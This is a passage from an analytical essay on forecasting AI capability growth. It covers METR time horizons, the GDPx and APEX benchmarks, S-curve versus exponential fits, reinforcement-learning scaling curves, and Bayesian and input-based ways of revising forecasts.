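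The horizons in the table are rough estimates from the logistic curve that METR uses. Each month's curve passes through the success rates of the two groups, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours taken as the groups' midpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
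| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would have needed more than a year and a half to double. The rates differ because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (by a factor of 3.6) than on the shorter ones (2.9), which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. For a given 50% horizon, a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

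The 80% result is much weaker than the 50% result. It requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. Rounding in the published percentages alone means the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October, so it might have doubled or even fallen slightly. With the same rounding, the 50% horizon is between 43 and 58 minutes in March and between 126 and 140 minutes in October.

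Naam used more detailed monthly data, so his figure does not depend on this extrapolation. He also raised OpenAI's reported horizon to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faults in the agents' tools. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of this correction. If 10% of tasks are unsolvable, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. If 20% are unsolvable, it has to complete all the others, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. To succeed 50% of the time overall, it would have to complete only 56% of the solvable tasks in the first case and 63% in the second.

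METR describes the same problem for even higher thresholds. If faulty tasks kept scores from rising above 98%, its method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

Mistakes in estimating task lengths also push the 80% figure down. They place some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, so success seems to depend less on length than it does, and the fitted curve is too flat.

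Comparing horizons as short as nine and 16 minutes is especially unreliable, because both fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as METR's tasks get longer. If OpenAI's and Google's tasks behave similarly, a small difference in ability or in the correction for bad requests could produce the whole gap between the two companies' horizons.

### Whether people delegated harder work

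OpenAI's series covers whatever tasks researchers gave their agents, and those tasks can change from month to month. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code for inference and serving stacks, the software that runs finished models.

Suppose half of all delegated tasks are monitoring and half are writing serving code. At OpenAI's success rates, agents complete 52% of them. If researchers grow more ambitious and monitoring falls to a quarter of the total, the overall rate drops to about 39% even though the agents haven't changed. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a two-hour monitoring task and a two-hour coding task would still be in the same group.

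Researchers' use of the agents was changing quickly. In October the median researcher's daily usage was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. The increase could come from more tasks, harder tasks or more computation per task. If researchers were handing over harder work, the success rates understate how fast the agents improved. Researchers may also have learned to avoid requests that agents handle badly, in which case the rates overstate the improvement. The success rates alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

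Naam's claim about the level is better supported than his claim about growth. Even at 50% success, the October horizon of a little over two hours is about one-eighteenth of a working week, so agents do far worse on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's at either threshold. A tenfold difference in how the two organisations count human time would explain much of that gap, but not all.

The size of the slowdown depends on the threshold. A doubling time of five months at 50% is longer than METR's 3.6 months, and over seven months the gap between the two series would widen by about half. This supports Naam's view that the distance from the benchmarks is increasing, but the slowdown is much milder than the one he finds at 80%.

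The 80% horizons on METR's chart can suggest a plateau shortly before a large increase. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on record, 4 hours and 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as older models. By early 2026, Mythos Preview had reached four hours at 80%, about nine times as long, an increase far too large to come from METR's revisions of its tasks and code.

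### How others read the evidence

MIT Technology Review found that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between OpenAI's tasks and METR's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's study of Anthropic as evidence of a twofold speedup with no clear bottleneck ahead. He says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. However, METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and Naam objects that too little real research consists of them.

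Both sides could be right about what they measured. Agents may be improving at checkable tasks twice as fast as before and still fail at half of the work researchers give them. A forecast depends on how much of the improvement on checkable tasks carries over to that work, and so far outsiders have little evidence of this. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic found too much missing from METR's study. It also reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is far more worried than Naam, called for much more and better concrete evidence.

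### GDPx and what a single reading can show

Tests written outside the AI companies cover a wider range of professional work. In GDPx, the SemiAnalysis test whose ranking depended partly on safety filters, agents have up to eight hours for each task and work in realistic settings. In the finance tasks, for example, they must search thousands of files for what they need. Tamindir reports that SemiAnalysis tested 20 models, mostly in their makers' own scaffolds, and that the best completed 12% of the tasks. No model completed any law task, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

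SemiAnalysis wants GDPx to replace OpenAI's GDPval, in which a model produces a finished document from a single request. *GDPval* (2025) describes tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, and its main measure is how often graders prefer the model's work to a professional's. A model could do well on GDPval and badly on GDPx if it writes good documents but cannot find the right information or keep a long project on track.

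A score of 12% shows that these agents could not be trusted to do this work alone in November 2026, but measuring how fast they were improving takes scores from at least two dates. Suppose the log odds of success on GDPx rise by 1.3 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond before adjusting for cost. The best system would then have scored under 4% a year earlier and would score about 33% a year later. If the log odds were constant, it would score 12% on all three dates, and the November result alone can't distinguish between the two cases.

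The level of the scores depends on the tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026), by Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, is another test of long professional tasks, written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, where the best listed score is 59.1%, for Qwen4 Max. Since both tests are meant to cover long professional work, the difference between 12% and 59% comes at least partly from the choice of tasks and the rules for passing them.

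The zeros in law are especially hard to interpret, because if an agent must meet every requirement of a task to pass, it can improve steadily and still score zero. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the GDPx tasks, and they have an interest in showing that models still need more data. If they sell similar tasks for training, later scores may rise because models have practised that kind of task.

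### Which series might have plateaued

Neither METR's time horizon on checkable tasks nor OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to eight hours looks like a plateau. The designs for new evaluations are still poor, but they improved over the past year. GDPx and the scoring of philosophical arguments each provide only one comparison, so we can't yet tell whether either shows a plateau.

The 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is the best candidate. Slow growth there would mean that agents are succeeding more often at longer tasks but remain unreliable on short, ordinary requests. A rising 50% horizon would not show this unreliability, which would matter to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

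OpenAI could test this by keeping a fixed sample of past requests, removing those its own specialists cannot complete as written, and running every new model on the rest. The useful figures would be the measured success rates on tasks of five, 15 and 30 minutes, without a fitted curve. If those rates stayed near 80% over several releases while success on longer tasks kept rising, reliability would have plateaued. A similar result at Google would make it unlikely that the cause was one company's tools or habits.

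SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months. A plateau in professional work would become plausible if new models gained almost nothing over two or three updates on the same tasks, under the same time limit and with partial credit for incomplete work. Testing 2025 models on the current tasks would give an earlier answer. Scores close to 12% would mean that progress on this kind of work had already been slow for a year, and scores close to zero would rule that out.

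## Fitting S-curves to capability data

Once a measure has enough readings, a forecaster can fit a curve to them and extend it. Most charts of the time horizon use an exponential, which never levels off. An S-curve starts in almost the same way, then slows and approaches a ceiling. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the slowdown had already begun. Results from later language models showed that their curve was wrong. It is less clear whether anyone could have known this from the data available at the time.

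### The logistic formula

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve. Its value at time t is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. r is the proportional growth rate at the start. The inflection point t₀ is the time when growth begins to slow. At t₀ the exponent is zero, so y is always K/2, half the ceiling.

The growth rate is r · y · (1 − y/K). When y is far below the ceiling K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At the inflection point, y is half of K, so proportional growth has fallen to half its starting rate. At 90% of the ceiling, it has fallen to a tenth.

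The inflection point is visible only on a chart with a linear vertical axis. On a logarithmic axis, an exponential is a straight line, while a logistic curve starts out nearly straight and gradually flattens.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose a time horizon would follow an exponential path x if nothing held it back. A ceiling K lowers the value to

x / (1 + x/K)

The table compares a ceiling of 500 minutes with one of 5,000.

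| Exponential path (minutes) | With a ceiling of 500 | With a ceiling of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 250 | 167 | 238 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 833 |
| 4,000 | 444 | 2,222 |

At 250 minutes, the two curves give horizons of 167 and 238 minutes. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 on its enlarged set of tasks is 117 to 480 minutes, which includes both values. From there, the horizon can only triple under the lower ceiling but can grow 21-fold under the higher one.

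Measuring more models helps because some of the errors average out. But the forecaster has to estimate both the growth rate and the ceiling from the same points, and a faster rate with a low ceiling can look much like a slower rate with a high one.

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the problem as estimating the damping term, the part of the growth formula that slows the curve. This term may be invisible in early data. When a measure is at 2% of its ceiling, damping reduces its growth rate by only 2%, and no existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect that reduction.

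The problem remains even when the data come from an S-curve. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated points from a known S-curve, added error and refitted the curve as more points arrived. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase. They were still wrong with more than 40 points, in the nearly straight middle section, and became right only once the data began to level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data already run past the inflection point.

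Forecasting is much easier if the ceiling K is known from another source. Then log(y / (K − y)) follows a straight line over time, and a few early points are enough to estimate that line. In an epidemic, the size of the population limits the number of cases. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, although faulty questions may put the real limit lower. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for the time horizon.

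### The fit to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Only three of the models came out after that date (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max), so the evidence that growth had begun to slow depends heavily on them. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve, but reported an inflection far in the future.

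Ge and colleagues drew the ceiling on a chart without giving its value, but it can be roughly estimated. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 50 minutes, and GPT-5 scored 137 minutes on the same scale that August. A logistic curve that passes through both points and has its inflection on 6 June levels off at about three and a half hours. It initially doubles every two months, more than three times as fast as METR's long-run trend. The fit therefore implies that the progress of 2024 and 2025 was a short period of very rapid growth that was already half over.

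### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. The difference matters a great deal when the horizons range from two seconds to more than two hours.

Fitting a curve by squared error in minutes gives almost no weight to the early models. If the curve is 20% too high for GPT-5, the error is about 27 minutes, or 751 when squared. If it is ten times too high for GPT-2, giving 20 seconds instead of two, the squared error is only 0.09. On a logarithmic scale, the squared error for GPT-2 is about 160 times as large as the one for GPT-5.

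The reconstructed curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of between one and two seconds in March 2023, while Nguyen and Fithian put it at four minutes. The error is more than seven doublings on a log scale, but it adds only about 16 squared minutes to the sum of squared errors, so a slightly better match to GPT-5 can outweigh it. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to all 15 models will differ in detail, but it is subject to the same tradeoff.

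Fitting the curve to horizons in minutes can be reasonable if the absolute length of the longest tasks is what matters. But METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, so in minutes it is largest for the newest models. The fit therefore gives the most weight to the least precise estimates, which also determine whether the curve appears to bend.

### A product of two curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, in which a base ability and a reasoning ability multiply each other:

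horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Both abilities depend on the release date. The reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason, so their horizon depends only on base ability. Multiplication reflects the idea that reasoning greatly improves a strong underlying model but is of little use without one. With a separate S-curve for each ability, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

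They tried exponentials and flexible curves called splines in place of the S-curves, and compared how far each version was from METR's horizons. The last column shows the square roots of their mean squared errors, so that the errors are in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizon in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Product, with S-curves | Success on tasks | 204 | 14 |
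| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 |
| Product, with splines | Success on tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Product, with exponentials | Success on tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve looks by far the best, but it is also the only one the researchers fitted by minimising the error in the table. The two exponential rows show how much this matters. The product with exponentials has a typical error three times as large as that of METR's exponential, even though it includes METR's exponential as a special case (setting γ₂ to zero removes the reasoning term). If both fits had minimised the same error, the more flexible one could not have done worse.

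Using the same error measure for every curve would still favour the S-curve. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is almost an exponential, so the best logistic fit to past data is always at least as good as the best exponential fit, even if growth is exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unfair and that they measured all the errors on the data used to fit the curves. A fairer test would judge each curve by its predictions for later models, as Epoch AI did in its study of acceleration.

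### What later models showed

When the analysis appeared, Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of nearly five hours on METR's original tasks, which was above the reconstructed ceiling. It was not among the 15 models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the analysis first in its list of S-curves that forecasters saw too early, and reproduces a chart in which the next model released is far above the fitted curve.

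METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes, so comparisons with later models have to allow for the change. If the S-curve's ceiling rises in the same proportion, it becomes about five and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is more than twice that, but its confidence interval began at five hours, so that result alone did not quite rule out the curve. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is seven times the adjusted ceiling, and no plausible conversion between the two sets of tasks would explain that gap.

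The exponential was closer but also too low. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about 13 hours, a third of a 40-hour week, by September 2026, when Astra came out. Progress had sped up while the S-curve implied it was slowing.

The product of two curves has not failed so clearly. It stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026, so its predictions for early 2026 were also too low. It levels off only after that, and its central claim, that reasoning would bring slower progress from mid-2026, has been tested for only a few months. METR's recent finding that horizons double every 3.6 months does not support that claim.

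Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They did not present the S-curve as a forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 is titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is a much stronger claim, but in its abstract they repeat their modest aim and call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

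The later data refute the specific claim that growth in METR's horizon had passed its inflection point by June 2025. The argument that a good fit to past data is weak evidence of which curve will hold next still stands, and the S-curve is an example, since it had the smallest error in the table and then failed. The argument that exponential growth may depend on further breakthroughs also stands, because several more months of fast growth cannot show what will drive growth in the following years.

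### Four curves that fit equally well

A reanalysis from early 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids some of these problems by using a single statistical model. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model estimates abilities and difficulties together. It also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and assumes ability follows one of four paths over time. A straight line in ability gives exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic curve gives faster growth, a power law can give growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off.

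All four curves fit the data from METR's enlarged task set, up to GPT-5.2, about equally well. Their scores for predicting observations left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, a small gap, and their predicted success rates are almost equally accurate. But the left-out observations come from the same period as the rest, so the test mostly measures how well each curve fills gaps in the record.

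The forecasts differ widely. The table gives the average dates at which each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals (each contains the date with 95% probability if the model is right).

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
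| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that its path is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which path to use. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat METR's human completion times as exact. For the 125-year horizon, the straight-line interval spans little more than two years, while the results across all four rows range from reaching it in 2028 to never reaching it.

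The data offer some evidence against an early slowdown, though this depends on the power law being a suitable shape. The power law could have shown growth slower than exponential, but the estimates favoured faster growth. In a version with a singularity, a date on which ability becomes infinite, the data barely moved the estimated date from the analysis's starting assumption.

Including data back to 2019 does not settle the question either. The scores differ by at most about three points, and the early models introduce a kink that no single smooth curve fits well. In a reply, a METR researcher guessed that a straight line or a slightly steeper power law would fit the full record best.

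The saturating curve in this reanalysis levels off in ability, while the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted levels off in minutes. Suppose the time horizon doubles with every five points of ability, and ability follows an S-curve that rises by 60 points in total. At the inflection point, ability still has 30 points to gain, so the horizon can double six more times, a 64-fold increase. If the S-curve is in minutes instead, the horizon can double only once more after the inflection point. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the exponential curve of the time horizon are essentially the same picture on different vertical axes. If so, a claim that progress has passed its inflection point means little unless it specifies the vertical axis.

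### Reinforcement learning as a controlled case

S-curves can predict well when a single process generates the data. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how a model's success rate rises during reinforcement learning. They used the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the training compute so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has been reached, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

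In their longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. A fit to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) gave a ceiling of 64.5%. As training continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, the results stayed close to the predicted curve. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so they used a margin of error of two points.

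The forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. Half of the gain had come by about 10,900 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The extrapolation therefore covered a rise of about three percentage points at most, not much more than the margin of error. The data were already well past the inflection point, so this result agrees with Sandberg and colleagues' findings.

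The predicted ceiling on the success rate depended on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours, it predicted 74%. The S-curve predicted 64.5% both times, and the success rate did level off near 65%. They could test these predictions by continuing the run, which took more computing time but no new techniques.

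The ceiling depended on both the training method and the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a ceiling of 71%. An S-curve fitted before such a change would have been accurate for the old method but a poor forecast of the field's progress.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the same S-curve formula with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the curves were often almost indistinguishable, and then trained to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. In the run on mathematics and programming, the average score and several individual test scores levelled off as the S-curve predicted, while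 the straight line increasingly overestimated the results.

Both runs started from the same model, and the early data did not show which would level off sooner. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. The success of Khatri and colleagues therefore depends on conditions that a chart of frontier models rarely meets: one model, one method, a fixed kind of task and enough data to show the curve flattening.

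### How a stack of S-curves can look exponential

A chart of the best models by release date combines the gains from many methods. The gains from each method may follow an S-curve, but overall capability can keep growing if new methods bring further gains as the old ones level off.

Suppose a new technique arrives every year, and each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by eight. Eight is three doublings, so the horizon doubles every four months on average. On a logarithmic chart, each technique adds a step of the same height, and if the steps overlap, the result looks like a straight line. If new techniques stop arriving, growth ends when the last one has had its full effect, and nothing in the line before then would show that it was the last.

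Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple version of this idea. They multiplied k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Here x is time, α is the spacing and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. Before the first inflection point, all k curves are growing exponentially, so their product grows at k times the rate of one. Each curve soon stops contributing to growth after it passes its inflection point. With five curves, the growth rate falls from about five times that of one curve to four times, then three, and so on to zero. After the last inflection point, the product stays above a quarter of its ceiling.

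They describe this as exponential progress that continues until the final inflection point, with a shrinking base. But on a logarithmic chart the line bends downward from the first inflection point onward, because the theorem fixes the number of curves in advance. Steady exponential growth requires new curves to replace the ones that have levelled off. In the theorem, every technique also grows exponentially long before anyone has invented it. Their two-part model is more realistic in this respect, because reasoning contributes nothing until developers begin to train for it.

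Aircraft speed records show how a series of S-curves can end. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved for a while and gave way to a better one. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft would have predicted too low a final speed, while extending the overall trend would have predicted speeds that aircraft never reached.

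The clearest successive S-curves in language models come from larger pretraining runs and training for reasoning. AI's contribution to its own development may be another, if METR's study of Anthropic is right about what caused the recent speedup. Ge and colleagues say that researchers can judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming only from knowledge of the field, not from curve fitting.

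### Whether a forecast needs an end point

No real quantity can grow exponentially forever, so some people argue that a forecast without an end point is incomplete. Readers who see an exponential chart with no stated limit may extend it as far as they like and make investment or career decisions on that basis. On this view, a forecaster who can't say exactly when growth will end should at least give a range of dates and name what will run out.

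People who prefer the exponential reply that it is a local model, meant for the next stretch of the curve. Engineers use straight-line approximations in the same way, knowing that they fail at the extremes. Adding a ceiling improves the forecast only if there is evidence of where it is. Without that evidence, noise in the latest points determines the fitted ceiling. There are also many kinds of S-curve, some of which slow down more gradually than they sped up, and early data are not enough to distinguish them.

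If growth follows a bent exponential with ceiling K, an exponential forecast of x is too high by a factor of 1 + x/K. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a forecast of 100 hours is 10% too high, a forecast of 1,000 hours is twice the true value, and a forecast of 10,000 hours is 11 times the true value. Someone planning for next year may therefore be able to ignore a ceiling that would make a ten-year forecast badly wrong.

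Setting the ceiling too low can be just as serious an error. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples besides the METR data. United Nations projections repeatedly showed countries' falling birth rates levelling off, and solar power forecasts repeatedly showed annual growth stalling, but both trends continued. These examples were chosen because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't show how often a predicted slowdown arrives on time. They do show that knowing a trend must end is poor evidence that it is ending now.

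The essay accepts that understanding the process is the best basis for a forecast, and offers a rule of thumb about how long trends last only for cases where that understanding is missing. It puts the burden of explanation on people who say AI will never reach some worrying level. But someone who extends the exponential by ten years is also making a claim about the process, namely that enough money, data and new methods will arrive to sustain it.

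A useful estimate of where an S-curve levels off has to come from evidence outside the fitted curve. For example, if progress depends on training compute growing fourfold a year, a limit on what companies can spend implies a date by which that growth has to slow. Other people can check the spending figures and the assumed link between compute and capability. If the estimate comes only from the last three points on a chart, they have nothing comparable to check until the next model is released.

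## How to revise a forecast after a stall

Few forecasters have solid evidence about where growth will end, but when a measure stops rising, they still have to decide how far to move their forecast dates. Under Bayes' rule, that decision should depend on how likely they thought an end to growth was before the stall, and on how much more likely the stall would be if growth were ending than if it were going to resume.

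### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that growth in capability has recently halved, and an 85% chance that it has continued as before. A measure then stays flat for six months. The forecaster judges that this had a 50% chance of happening if growth has halved and a 15% chance if it has not. Bayes' rule gives

P(halved | flat) = (0.15 × 0.50) / (0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.075 / 0.2025 ≈ 37%

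The same calculation is easier to reuse with odds. The starting odds of halved growth are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.15 = 3.3, meaning the flat half-year was 3.3 times as likely with halved growth as without it. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.59, which is again a probability of 37%.

A saturated test would show a flat line whether or not growth had halved, so the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, and the chance of a slowdown stays at 15%. More often, the forecaster only suspects saturation. Suppose there is an even chance that the test is saturated, and that a saturated test has a 90% chance of a flat half-year whether or not growth has halved. The overall probability of a flat half-year is then 70% if growth has halved and 52.5% if it has not. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the chance of a slowdown rises only to 19%.

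The chance of a flat half-year under normal growth is about 15% if record-setting models arrive at random, at an average of 3.8 a year. Halving that rate raises the chance to 39%. The example uses 50% to allow also for new records too small to show above the measurement error. Real flat spells can last longer than this suggests. Growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, was slow for 14 months before the fast rise of 2024.

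People who follow many measures and discuss only the flat one need a different ratio. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one is flat for half a year is 80% under normal growth and almost 100% under halved growth. The ratio is about 1.25, so the chance of a slowdown rises from 15% to 18%.

Rising scores are also evidence. In the original example, a half-year that isn't flat lowers the chance of a slowdown from 15% to about 9%. If someone moves a forecast later after every flat period but never earlier after a rising one, the forecast will drift later regardless of the underlying trend.

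The effect on dates can be smaller than the change in probability suggests. If a milestone is six doublings away and each takes four months, it arrives in two years, or in four if the growth rate has halved. Raising the probability of that slowdown from 15% to 37% lengthens the average wait by about five months. The median stays at two years because normal growth is still more likely.

### Where the starting probability comes from

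With the same likelihood ratio of 3.3, a forecaster who started at 5% would end at 15%, and one who started at 40% would end at 69%. Much of the disagreement after a stall therefore comes from forecasters' different starting estimates.

In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests Lindy's law as a default. The law holds that a process nobody understands will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. In his example, a visitor walks past a geyser and reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, since the visitor would have had to arrive right at the end of a very long cycle. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

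Alexander turns this into a probability with a Pareto distribution. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of changing within the next d years of

d / (t + d)

Most people date the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. It then has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting another seven. For a change within about 15 months, the formula gives the 15% used in the worked example.

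The result depends heavily on the start date, which the formula does not determine. Alexander notes that one could also begin in 2017, which lowers the figure to 18%. Someone who thinks the present trend began with reasoning models in late 2024 would call it two years old and get 50%.

The 22% estimate from Lindy's law covers any change in the shape of the trend, including acceleration. Time horizons have left their original trend by growing faster. The chance of a slowdown must therefore be lower than 22%, but Lindy's law doesn't show how much lower.

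The geyser argument also assumes that the visitor arrives at a random moment, but people tend to ask whether AI progress is ending just after a chart has flattened or a release has disappointed them. A forecaster who raises the starting probability because of a flat chart, and then applies Bayes' rule to the same chart, has counted the chart twice.

Lindy's law predicts how long AI progress will continue using only how long it has lasted so far. But even a sceptic knows something about what drives that progress, since data centres take years to build and investors can see how much companies plan to spend. A forecaster who could measure these causes directly would have little use for Lindy's law.

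### Forecasts built from inputs

Another way to revise a forecast is to estimate how long the main inputs to progress (compute, money, electricity and data) can keep growing. Epoch AI applied this approach to reasoning models in May 2025. Companies had been increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every few months, while total training compute grew about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training took up a large share of the total, it could grow no faster than the total. Epoch AI thought this might happen within about a year, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow.

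If reasoning training begins at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up with the total in about ten months. A slowdown from this cause could therefore have appeared by the middle of 2026.

No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Faisal reports that METR's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months then. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so Epoch AI may still have been right about that. Its mistake was to infer slower overall progress from slower growth in one input. Its calculation left out the use of AI in research, which METR credited with most of Anthropic's speedup.

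Toby Ord, who considers reinforcement learning an inefficient use of compute, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Nobody can check that yet, but his account would gain support if companies kept adding compute at the old rate in 2027 and models improved more slowly, and lose support if spending levelled off but models kept improving.

Outsiders have little access to the evidence that input models need. Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in its own conclusion about bottlenecks at Anthropic, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

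An input model also has to link inputs to capability, usually with a fitted trend. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wrote the scenario AI 2027, has explained its difficulties in making this link. Its model estimates when a company will have enough effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) to build an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

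The project originally used METR's time horizon to set that requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had huge weaknesses. It is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

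They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after another.

Uplift is hard to measure, however. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 12. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the uplift is about 1.7. Subtracting 1 from each estimate leaves figures that differ by a factor of about 16, or four doublings. The questions differ, since one is about a person's own work and the other about a whole team, but a forecast that starts from uplift is still subject to this uncertainty.

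### Separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

A forecast of a score also has to specify how testers will run the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made two forecasts for this reason. Both go through a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two answers and choose the better one:

Elo = c · (release date) + d

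score = σ(e · Elo + f)

The first line is a straight-line trend through the best-rated models. The second is an S-curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores. Ratings have no maximum, so their trend can continue after scores on a benchmark level off near the top.

The weak-elicitation forecast is based on runs of 17 models in one simple scaffold, with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. The strong-elicitation forecast also includes the best scores on public leaderboards, where developers had used more elaborate scaffolds and more attempts. The table gives forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

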